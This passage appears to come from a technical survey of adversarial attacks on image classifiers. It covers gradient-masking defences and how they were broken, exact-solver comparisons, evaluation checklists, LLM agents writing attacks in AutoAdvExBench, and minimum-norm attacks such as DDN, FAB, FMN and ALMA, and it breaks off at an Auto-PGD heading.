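One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the loss is broken into many small pieces, and the gradient on one piece gives no information about the next. Its inventors reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network with this change and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by estimating the average slope around each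 point from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies, at each of 100 steps. This lowered accuracy to 0% and 0.16% respectively, so the defence had removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

Another defence, *The Odds are Odd*, failed for a different reason. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits shift too much. PGD examples stand out because the model is unusually confident about them, and Carlini–Wagner examples stand out because they sit so close to the boundary that noise changes their label. The inventors reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. They took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and minimised the distance between the two sets of logits:

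$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The resulting examples always fooled the classifier. The defence detected only 17% of them, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. Averaging this objective over the noise reduced detection to 0%, below the rate at which the defence rejects normal images.

PGD would have failed here even with a perfect optimiser, because the detector rejects the example with the highest loss. The fault is in the objective, so more steps or restarts wouldn't help.

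### How far attacks are from the true minimum

All these studies compare attacks with each other, so they show that one attack was weak but not how close the stronger one is to optimal. For very small networks, an exact solver can determine this.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used the solver Reluplex, which either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves none exists. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack first, then used Reluplex in a binary search to find the true minimum to within 0.001. Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 units each. They attacked ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes, which gave 90 cases per row of the table, and repeated the tests on an adversarially trained copy of the network. The distances cover only the cases the solver finished, and the last column is the average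 of the individual gaps.

| Network and norm | Cases solved | Carlini–Wagner distance | True minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues set aside the row with six solved cases and concluded that iterative attacks are close to optimal. This agrees with Mądry's conjecture that no first-order attack does much better than PGD.

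Some of the attack's errors were much larger than the average. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, and for one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network the gaps ranged from 21% to 47% across target classes. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a poor local minimum. A small initial push towards the true minimum fixed this, but random pushes did not help much, so random restarts may be least useful when gradient descent gets stuck this way.

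For the ordinary network under ℓ∞, the average Carlini–Wagner distance was 0.042 in the solved cases and about 0.078 in the 52 unsolved ones. The solver tended to finish where the attack had already found a small perturbation, and the attack may do best in those cases.

The same experiment gave the first proof that adversarial training had done more than defeat existing attacks. In the 35 cases solved for both networks, adversarial training raised the average true minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, though the minimum fell in seven of them.

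Exact methods scale badly because each ReLU unit is either on or off, and a solver may have to consider many combinations. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Reluplex could take a few hours to check one input to a network with 300 hidden units. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits later work, including that of Tjeng and colleagues, with making the search more efficient. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake represented each unit's state as a 0-or-1 variable. For one MNIST classifier at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of test images and proved that the rest had none. On the robustly trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they tested, their method found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based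 attack.

A 12% gap on a network with 72 hidden units is probably a poor predictor of the gap on larger networks. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the Carlini–Wagner attack's median perturbation was more than twice the size of SuperDeepFool's, and the true minimum may be smaller than either.

### Checks that catch a failed attack

Without an exact solver, researchers can look for results that would be impossible if the attack were working. Athalye and colleagues listed five:

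- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients beats one that has it.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger perturbation budget does not produce more successes.

Published results often contained these signs. Adversarial examples transferred from another model had cut thermometer encoding's accuracy from 80% to 67%, a drop the white-box attack should have easily achieved. One of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study still classified some MNIST digits correctly at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image into a grey square. But passing all five checks doesn't rule out masking, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledged.

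*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) expanded this kind of advice into a longer checklist. It recommends that researchers state what the attacker knows and may change, attack the complete defence, confirm that more iterations no longer improve the attack, and try attacks that don't use gradients. It also recommends counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each fool a model on a different half of the images, its accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but an attacker who uses both can fool it on every image.

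DeepSec, a platform that compared 13 defences under 16 attacks, broke several of these rules. In *A Critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (2019), Nicholas Carlini argued that DeepSec's results were fundamentally flawed. DeepSec tested each defence on adversarial examples made for an undefended model, the same mistake that had made the denoiser look robust. It also averaged accuracy over attacks. A defence that keeps 90%, 80% and 0% accuracy under three attacks averages 57%, but an attacker can choose the third and succeed every time. Carlini also objected that faulty implementations made attacks and defences look less effective than they were.

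Checklists depend on people following them. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) instead proposed six tests that software can run automatically on an attack. Each test corresponds to a specific failure and a way to fix it.

| Failure | What the test detects | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | Gradients are zero or unavailable | Use BPDA |
| Stochastic gradients | The loss is unstable around the image | Average gradients with EOT |
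| Implementation error | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a different point | Return the best point found |
| Attack has not converged | The loss is still improving at the end | Run more steps or change the step size |
| Attack is not adaptive | It fools the model it was optimised on but not the full defence | Attack the full defence |
| Misclassification is out of reach | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss function |

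These tests are useful for finding out why a run went wrong, but passing all six doesn't guarantee a good result. An attack that converges smoothly to a poor local minimum, like those on the image of a 9, could pass them all.

### A claim from 2026

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. During training, the model picks a label, sometimes at random, and receives a reward if the label is right. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 56% accuracy under 250 steps of PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 7, compared with 5% for one trained in the usual way.

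That budget allows a root mean square change of about 32 of the 256 levels per pixel value, and is about 40 times the average perturbation Carlini and Wagner needed on their CIFAR-10 network. An accuracy of 56% at such a large budget is reason to suspect that the attack was weak.

Zou and colleagues ran most of the standard checks, including AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The table shows accuracy under attack for the six-layer networks.

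| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2, ε = 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| PGD, ℓ∞, ε = 16/255 | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| AutoAttack, lowest figure | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Examples transferred from the ordinary network, ℓ2, ε = 7 | – | 8.3% |

The advantage nearly disappears in every row but the first. Transferred examples beat the direct attack by a wide margin, which is one of Athalye's warning signs. Raising the ℓ2 budget from 0.5 to 7 lowered the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy only from 71% to 56%, which is another warning sign, though Zou and colleagues described it as graceful degradation.

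The ℓ∞ results also contradict the headline figure. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 16/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 3.5, so every perturbation allowed in the third row is also allowed in the first, where the ℓ2 budget is 7. True robust accuracy at that budget is therefore at most about 4%.

Zou and colleagues accept that adversarial examples still exist for these networks but are harder to find with gradients. They attribute this to smaller gradients and to gradient directions that change from step to step. Small gradients should not matter much, since ℓ2 PGD divides each gradient by its length. Directions that keep reversing may mean that the step size was too large, because a step of 0.3 is longer than the perturbation that many CIFAR-10 images need.

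An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 kept 46% accuracy under the same ℓ2 attack, and a pretrained one kept 68%. Zou and colleagues attributed this to the architecture. The known adversarial perturbations for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are so small that a failed attack is a much more likely explanation.

Zou and colleagues' better-supported claim is that reinforcement learning helps when combined with adversarial training. The combination kept 32.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone. But their adversarial training used single-step examples with a budget of only 3/255, so the baseline was weak. The combination reached 38.5% under ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255, less than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 for a different network. Zou and colleagues left attacks designed for their defence to future work.

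### Automating adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could write such attacks. They gave the models working code for 75 defences, 51 of them research code and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course, and asked for adversarial versions of 1,000 images within a fixed ℓ∞ budget. An attack counted as successful if it cut accuracy to less than half its clean value.

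General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the research code, got this far on the 51 defences:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Make the fast gradient sign method work | 13 |
| Make an iterative attack work | 11 |

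Many failures had mundane causes. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Other failures came from gradient masking. In one case the agent replaced the gradient of a non-differentiable step with the sum of the input pixels, which let the code run but was useless for an attack. When an iterative attack failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

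Defences were much easier to break when their code was tidy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences but far fewer of the real ones (the paper reports the count as both six and nine). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13 of the simplified ones.

Eleven successes out of 51 show that software can automate some adaptive attacks. The success rates are a poor guide to what current models can do, because the models tested were from early 2025. Some of the defences may also be robust enough that no attack could meet the threshold. An agent's success against a new defence is useful because the adversarial images are easy to verify, but an agent that fails may have missed an attack that a person would have found.

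## From 2018: faster minimum-norm attacks

The Carlini–Wagner attack finds small perturbations, but it can need tens of thousands of gradients per image, largely because it repeats the whole optimisation for each value of its constant c. From 2018, researchers tried to find perturbations at least as small with a thousand gradients or fewer. Their attacks differ mainly in how they set the direction and distance to move the image, and in how much computation each step takes.

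### Decoupled direction and norm

In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) looked at the constants that the Carlini–Wagner search chose for MNIST images. These ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and adversarially trained networks often needed larger ones. No single constant suits every image, so they designed an attack that doesn't have one. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) keeps a radius ε, which starts at 1, and repeats these steps:

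1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image and scale it to length α.
2. Add the scaled gradient to the current perturbation, which gives the new direction.
3. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the model misclassifies the current image, and by 1 + γ if it doesn't.
4. Rescale the new perturbation to ℓ2 length ε, then clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

DDN returns the smallest adversarial perturbation it found. Rony and colleagues used γ = 0.05 and lowered α from 1 to 0.01 during the run. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass.

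To see how the radius changes, suppose the direction is already fixed and the boundary lies at a distance of 0.92 along it.

| Step | Label of the current image | ε multiplied by | New ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct (original image) | 1.05 | 1.050 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.948 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.900 |
| 5 | correct | 1.05 | 0.945 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.898 |
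| 7 | correct | 1.05 | 0.943 |

From step 3 the radius jumps back and forth across the boundary. Each pair of jumps multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful radii shrink by 0.25% every two steps, from 0.948 to 0.945 to 0.943. By step 25 the smallest successful radius is 0.922. In a real run the direction changes at the same time, and the repeated jumps test whether the new direction allows a smaller perturbation.

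Carlini and Wagner had found that cross-entropy led to larger perturbations than the logit difference. Cross-entropy does less harm in DDN, which never adds the loss to the perturbation size. Whether the radius grows depends only on the predicted label, and DDN scales the gradient to a fixed length, so changes in the gradient's size have no effect. DDN could still fail on a model with very large logits, however, because scaling can't help if the gradient has rounded to zero.

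The table shows the median ℓ2 perturbation for 1,000 images from each dataset, on ordinarily trained networks.

| Dataset | DDN, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.45 | 1.41 | 2.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.133 | 0.145 | 0.150 |
| ImageNet | 0.323 | 0.398 | 0.266 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack used between 21,000 and 54,000 gradients per image. On ImageNet, it took over 35 hours to attack 1,000 images, while DDN took 10 minutes. When Rony and colleagues limited the Carlini–Wagner attack to 100 steps, it always did worse than DDN, even though they tuned its settings for each dataset and left DDN's unchanged.

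They emphasised that DDN had the lowest mean perturbation on ImageNet, which is true of their longer runs. But DeepFool had a lower median with only 41 gradients, and DDN's median was still 0.319 after 1,000 steps. This may be because DDN rounded its images to 256 levels at every step. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.266 spread over a whole ImageNet picture changes a typical pixel value by about an eighth of a level, which rounding would erase. DeepFool was much weaker than DDN on adversarially trained networks, with a median of 0.96 on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, against 0.59 for DDN.

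DDN was also fast enough for adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on DDN examples kept 67.6% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 56.1% for the network from Mądry and colleagues. They had trained theirs against ℓ∞ perturbations, so the comparison is weak evidence about which attack is better to train on.

### The Brendel–Bethge attack

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack, usually known as the Brendel–Bethge attack, that starts from an image the model already misclassifies rather than from the original. In the paper's experiments, this was the nearest real image to which the model gave a different label. The attack first runs a binary search of up to ten steps along the line between this image and the original to find a point on the decision boundary, which is often far from the original. It then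 moves along the boundary towards the original.

The attack starts on the far side of the boundary because of gradient masking. An attack that starts at the original image relies on gradients there, which may be useless if the model masks them. Brendel and colleagues argued that gradients are most likely to be reliable near the boundary, where the true class and its rival have nearly equal scores.

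Write m for the margin by which the true class's logit leads, b for the gradient of m at the current point x̃, and s for the next step. The attack chooses s by solving

$$\min_s \; \|\tilde{x} + s - x\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad b^\top s = -m(\tilde{x}), \;\; \|s\|_2^2 \le r, \;\; \tilde{x}+s \in [0,1]^d$$

The equality keeps the new point on the boundary, assuming the boundary is flat nearby. The limit r, called the trust region, keeps the step short because that assumption is less reliable farther away. Among the points that meet both constraints, the attack picks the one closest to the original image, so one small optimisation problem sets both the direction and the size of the step. General-purpose solvers were too slow and unstable for images, so Brendel and colleagues derived their own solver for each norm. Each step takes one forward pass, one backward pass and one run of the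 solver.

Brendel, Bethge and their colleagues tested their attack on six networks, five of them defended. The gains were largest on Mądry's MNIST network, where the median ℓ2 perturbation was 1.15, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network the three attacks were almost level, at 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the medians were 0.13 for the Brendel–Bethge attack, 0.14 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.24 for DDN. In the DDN paper's own tests, on a different ImageNet network, DDN had done better than Carlini–Wagner.

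The ℓ∞ comparison used one budget per network. At ε = 0.33, Mądry's MNIST network had a robust accuracy of 60.1% under PGD and 49.1% under the new attack. On the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.03, the two attacks differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

Brendel and colleagues reported that their ℓ2 attack usually came close to its final result in 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini–Wagner often needed several hundred. But they chose the best settings separately for each number of queries and ran every attack five times per setting. With a single setting and a single run, their attack did 15% to 19% worse, much like PGD and Carlini–Wagner. Its main practical advantage is that it is hard to set up badly. Making the trust region a hundred times too large or too small worsened its results by less than 15%, whereas a tenfold error in Carlini–Wagner's learning rate worsened that attack's results by almost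 50%.

### Fast adaptive boundary

Croce and Hein designed the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) to correct DeepFool, which heads for the boundary without any pull back towards the original image. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Estimate the distance to the boundary with each rival class, as DeepFool does, and treat the nearest boundary as a flat plane.
2. Find the point on this plane nearest to the current image and the point on it nearest to the original image, keeping both within the valid pixel range.
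3. Move to a weighted average of those two points.
4. If the model misclassifies the result, record it if it is the closest so far, then go 10% of the way back to the original image.

The weight on the point nearest to the original image is

$$a = \min\left(\frac{d_{\text{cur}}}{d_{\text{cur}} + d_{\text{orig}}},\; a_{\max}\right)$$

where the two distances run from the current and the original image to the plane. Croce and Hein set the cap to 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The plane is accurate only near the current image, so when that image is already close to the boundary, the attack mostly stays there. FAB also overshoots each step slightly to help it cross the boundary, and it ends with a short search along the line back to the original image.

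The two-dimensional example from DeepFool, with the score 2 − x₁² − x₂ and a start at (0.5, 0), shows the effect. DeepFool stopped at (1.375, 0.875), 1.24 from the start, although the boundary is 0.858 away. Without the overshoot, FAB's first iteration reaches the same point, since the current image is still the original one. FAB then moves back toward the start, to (1.288, 0.788), and recomputes the plane. The nearest point on the new plane to the current image is (1.137, 0.729), and the nearest to the start is (1.300, 0.311). With a weight of 0.1 on the second point, FAB moves to (1.154, 0.687), which the model still misclassifies at a distance of 0.95 from the start. One more iteration reduces the distance to 0.92.

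FAB has no step size to tune and is unaffected by multiplying all of a model's logits by a constant. Croce and Hein showed why this matters on a CIFAR-10 network whose inventors claimed 31.4% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. PGD with cross-entropy left it with 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the logits by a million cut this to 12.9%, and a larger step size then cut it to 2.5%. FAB reduced the original network's accuracy to 0.3% without adjustment.

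Croce and Hein mainly compared average robust accuracy, taken over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and five budgets for each. Under ℓ2, it was 35.6% for FAB with 100 restarts, 44.9% for PGD with 100 restarts and 45.1% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Much of this gap comes from one model, Mądry's MNIST network. These are its accuracies at an ℓ2 budget of 2:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 64.4% |
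| PGD, 100 restarts | 57.8% |
| FAB, 1 run | 15.6% |
| FAB, 10 restarts | 1.8% |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 0.2% |

Without that network, the averages were 39.6% for FAB, 43.0% for PGD and 40.9% for Carlini–Wagner. PGD was slightly stronger than FAB on a simplified version of ImageNet under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The mean perturbation on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 0.21 for both FAB and Carlini–Wagner.

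FAB is fast only with few restarts. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it took 1,209 seconds with 10 restarts and 12,093 seconds with 100 restarts, compared with 3,691 seconds for Carlini–Wagner. PGD took 31,900 seconds to cover the five budgets, though skipping images it had already fooled at a smaller budget would have saved some of that time.

Each iteration of FAB needs a gradient for every class, which testers can count as one backward pass or as one pass per class, making ten on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein proposed a version that considers the boundary with only one chosen rival class at a time.

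### Fast minimum-norm

DDN works only for ℓ2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended its adjustable radius to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Their fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) replaces cross-entropy with the logit margin m and has three rules for the radius:

- If the attack has not yet found an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary from the gradient and sets $\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_p + m/\|\nabla m\|_q$, where q is the dual norm.
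- If it has found one but the current image has its correct label again, it multiplies ε by 1 + γ.
- If the model misclassifies the current image, it multiplies ε by 1 − γ, or uses the size of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.

For the linear classifier in the first section, the first rule immediately gives the exact minimum radius, 0.2 under ℓ∞ or 0.306 under ℓ2, whereas DDN would start from a radius of 1. On a real network, the first rule gives only an estimate, which the other two rules refine.

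FMN also shrinks γ during the run, from 0.05 or 0.3 at the start to 0.0001 at the end. DDN's radius still changes by 5% in its last step, while FMN's changes by only 0.01%, so FMN can end much closer to the boundary.

FMN sets the direction with a gradient step that lowers the margin, then projects the perturbation into the ball of radius ε. A perturbation already shorter than ε keeps its length, whereas DDN would stretch it. Pintor and colleagues found that stretching hinders the search under other norms, especially those that favour sparse changes. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, and the projection takes little computation.

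The gradient step always has a fixed ℓ2 length, even in the ℓ∞ attack. Such a step is spread over thousands of pixels and changes each one very little. Pintor and colleagues therefore tried initial step sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 for ℓ∞.

Pintor and colleagues allowed every attack at least 1,000 forward passes per run and repeated each run with several settings. Taking the best result for each image, the median ℓ2 perturbation on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network was 0.61 for FMN, 0.63 for Brendel–Bethge, 0.64 for DDN, 0.66 for FAB and 0.67 for Carlini–Wagner. The ℓ∞ medians were 0.032 for FMN and Brendel–Bethge and 0.033 for FAB. FMN did worse than DDN on an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, with a median ℓ2 perturbation of 0.94 against 0.79. They suggested that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images slow FMN's first steps on such models.

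On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞, FMN took 25 milliseconds per forward pass, Brendel–Bethge 61 and FAB 85. Under ℓ2, FMN, DDN, Brendel–Bethge and Carlini–Wagner all took between 24 and 27 milliseconds. Brendel and colleagues' claim that their solver adds little time therefore holds for ℓ2 on this network, but not for ℓ∞.

Pintor and colleagues also measured how many forward passes each attack needed to come within 10% of its own final result. On the same network under ℓ2, DDN needed 13, FAB 18, Brendel–Bethge 22, FMN 28 and Carlini–Wagner 67. A weak attack can do well on this measure, because one that stops improving early is soon close to its own final result.

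On two ordinary ImageNet networks, FMN also did at least as well as PGD at a fixed budget, although PGD needs to succeed only at that budget. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, with 1,000 forward passes for each attack, FMN fooled a ResNet-18 on 65.8% of images and PGD fooled it on 61.7%. Pintor and colleagues tuned both attacks on only 20 images, so tuning PGD more carefully might close the gap.

### Adjusting the penalty during the run

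Another way to speed up the Carlini–Wagner attack is to keep its weighted sum but change the weight at every step, which avoids starting again for each new value. In 2020, Rony and colleagues did this with a standard technique from constrained optimisation, the augmented Lagrangian method. They called their attack ALMA. It minimises

$$D(x+\delta, x) + P(h, \rho, \mu)$$

where D is the size of the perturbation under any differentiable measure. The constraint h is the margin by which the true class leads, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Rescaling the logits does not change h, which is negative exactly when the model misclassifies the image. The penalty P grows while the label is still correct:

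$$P(h, \rho, \mu) = \begin{cases} \mu h + \mu\rho h^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\rho^2 h^3 & \text{if } h \ge 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu h}{1 - \rho h} & \text{if } h < 0 \end{cases}$$

The multiplier μ is the slope of the penalty at the boundary, and ρ controls how quickly the slope changes on either side. After each step, ALMA computes the slope at the current h and moves μ towards it. With μ = ρ = 1, a correctly classified image at h = 0.5 has a slope of 2.125, so μ rises and the attack puts more weight on changing the label. A misclassified image at h = −0.5 has a slope of 0.44, so μ falls and the attack puts more weight on reducing the perturbation's size.

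The textbook method nearly solves the minimisation before each update to μ, which is too slow for an attack. Updating μ at every step is fast but makes μ spike, so ALMA keeps 90% of the old value and takes 10% from the new slope. With this smoothing, μ would rise from 1 to 1.11 in the first case. On one MNIST image, the smoothing reduced the final ℓ2 perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71.

Every ten steps, ALMA raises ρ by 20% if it has found no adversarial example and h has stopped improving. It keeps the step size constant until it finds its first adversarial example, then gradually lowers it to a hundredth of its starting value. The direction and size of each update depend on the gradient of the whole objective, which takes one forward and one backward pass to compute.

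Rony and colleagues compared the attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks and three ImageNet networks. In each set, one network had ordinary training and two had adversarial training. The table gives the geometric mean of the three median ℓ2 perturbations. The pass counts are for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Forward / backward passes | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 78,081 / 78,079 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
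| DDN | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| FAB | 2,001 / 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| FMN | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| ALMA, 100 steps | 100 / 100 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

With 100 steps, ALMA matched the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 using about 1/780 of the computation, and found much smaller perturbations on ImageNet. Auto-PGD, a fixed-budget attack, was run repeatedly to find the smallest perturbation budget that worked. It equalled ALMA's best result on CIFAR-10 and reached a perturbation size of 0.34 on ImageNet, but needed between 5,000 and 6,100 forward and backward passes each.

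ALMA was also the most reliable. With 1,000 steps under ℓ2, it succeeded on every image against all four MNIST networks, while FMN and FAB succeeded on about 96% on average. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only 3% of images against one of those networks. Rony and colleagues left out the Brendel–Bethge attack because its official code kept crashing.

Because D can be any differentiable measure, ALMA also works with measures that match human vision more closely than an ℓp norm does. Under CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look, ALMA's median distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.78, compared with 0.93 for a Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to the same measure. An earlier attack designed for CIEDE2000 had a median of 2.72, but Rony and colleagues found errors in its code that made it compute the wrong distances and gradients.

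Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, described the changing weight as a game between two players. One player changes the perturbation to minimise

$$\lambda_1 \|\delta\| + \lambda_2 \log\left(1 + e^{m(x+\delta)}\right)$$

where m is again the true class's margin. The other player adjusts the weights to penalise the first for leaving the label correct. Both move at every step, so the attack, primal–dual gradient descent (PDGD), doesn't have to restart for each new weight.

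The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are not smooth, which makes gradient descent on them unreliable, as Carlini and Wagner had found with ℓ∞. For such norms, Matyasko and Chau use a variant called PDPGD, which takes a gradient step on the loss alone to reach a point v and then handles the norm with a proximal step:

$$\text{prox}_t(v) = \arg\min_u \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - v\|_2^2 + t\|u\|$$

The proximal step finds a perturbation that is smaller than v but still close to it, and t sets the balance between the two. The minimum has an exact solution for ℓ1 and is easy to compute for ℓ∞. Take v = (0.30, −0.05, 0.12) and t = 0.1. Under ℓ1, every value moves towards zero by 0.1, or to zero if it is closer than that, which gives (0.20, 0, 0.02). Under ℓ∞, only the largest value shrinks, which gives (0.20, −0.05, 0.12). If two values were tied for largest, both would shrink, so the attack would not alternate between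 them.

Matyasko and Chau reported that their attacks outperformed the best existing ones under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet, against both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

### Comparing results across papers

Each paper reports that its attack is at least competitive with earlier ones, but the results can't be combined into a single ranking. Three of the papers give median ℓ2 perturbation sizes on Mądry's MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Each cell gives the MNIST result first and the CIFAR-10 result second.

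| Source of the measurements | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge | FAB | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN paper | 2.11 / 0.61 | 1.90 / 0.59 | – | – | – |
| Brendel–Bethge paper | 3.24 / 0.75 | 1.59 / 0.73 | 1.15 / 0.72 | – | – |
| FMN paper, best settings for each image | 4.22 / 0.67 | 1.71 / 0.64 | 1.34 / 0.63 | 1.36 / 0.66 | 1.23 / 0.61 |
| FMN paper, same settings for all images | 5.15 / 0.86 | 2.01 / 0.66 | 1.82 / 0.86 | 1.59 / 0.77 | 1.42 / 0.67 |

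On the CIFAR-10 network, DDN's median varies from 0.59 to 0.73 between papers, while the best and worst attacks within any of the first three rows differ by at most 0.06. A reader who took FMN's 0.61 from one paper and DDN's 0.59 from another would conclude that DDN was stronger, although FMN was stronger when Pintor and colleagues tuned both attacks for each image. The papers differ in their settings and implementations, and probably in the images they tested.

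Much of the variation in reported results for the Carlini–Wagner attack comes from differences in step budget. Its median perturbation size on the MNIST network was 2.11 when Rony and colleagues allowed it up to 90,000 steps, and 4.22 when Pintor and colleagues allowed it 2,250 per run. The shorter run is a fair test of the attack at that budget, but the attack can find smaller perturbations with more steps.

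Reported query counts can also leave out the computation spent on tuning. Pintor and colleagues' comparison at 1,000 queries counts only forward passes, so an FMN run uses 2,000 queries if one counts backward passes too. The results with the best settings for each image took 10 to 16 runs per image, or at least 20,000 queries counting both passes. When each attack used the same settings for every image, the Brendel–Bethge attack fell from second place on the CIFAR-10 network to a tie for last, while DDN hardly changed and finished slightly ahead of FMN.

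The MNIST network matters more for judging robustness. The Carlini–Wagner medians suggest that an attacker needs an ℓ2 perturbation of between 2 and 5 to fool it on half the images. The Brendel–Bethge attack, FAB and FMN, which search in different ways, all gave medians between 1.15 and 1.36 when tuned or repeated. This is consistent with Croce and Hein's separate FAB test, in which accuracy fell from 65.4% at a budget of 1 to 12.2% at 1.5. Most of this network's apparent ℓ2 robustness was due to the Carlini–Wagner attack failing to find smaller perturbations that worked.

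### Tuning FMN automatically

FMN still leaves several choices to the user. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) treats FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule as interchangeable parts and searches for the best combination, leaving the rule for the radius unchanged.

*HO-FMN* (2024) develops this for ℓ∞ attacks. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. It also starts FMN with no limit on the perturbation, so the radius doesn't constrain the search until after the first steps.

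Pintor and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much tuning can help. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, choosing FMN's settings for each image instead of using the same settings for all of them lowered the median perturbation size from 0.67 to 0.61 under ℓ2, but only from 0.034 to 0.032 under ℓ∞. A search over losses and optimisers might gain more, since Pintor and colleagues varied only the step sizes and the starting point. The search runs the attack many times, and a comparison with an untuned attack should count those queries. They add little per image if one search serves thousands of images, but tuning on a few dozen images for each new model can take longer than the attack itself.

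## From 2020: Auto-PGD, AutoAttack and standard robustness tests

The results of projected gradient descent (PGD) also depend on its settings, which most researchers who tested a defence chose themselves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two common choices that can make PGD overestimate robustness. They replaced both, then combined the new attacks with two existing ones in AutoAttack, a test with no settings for the user to tune.

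### Auto-PGD

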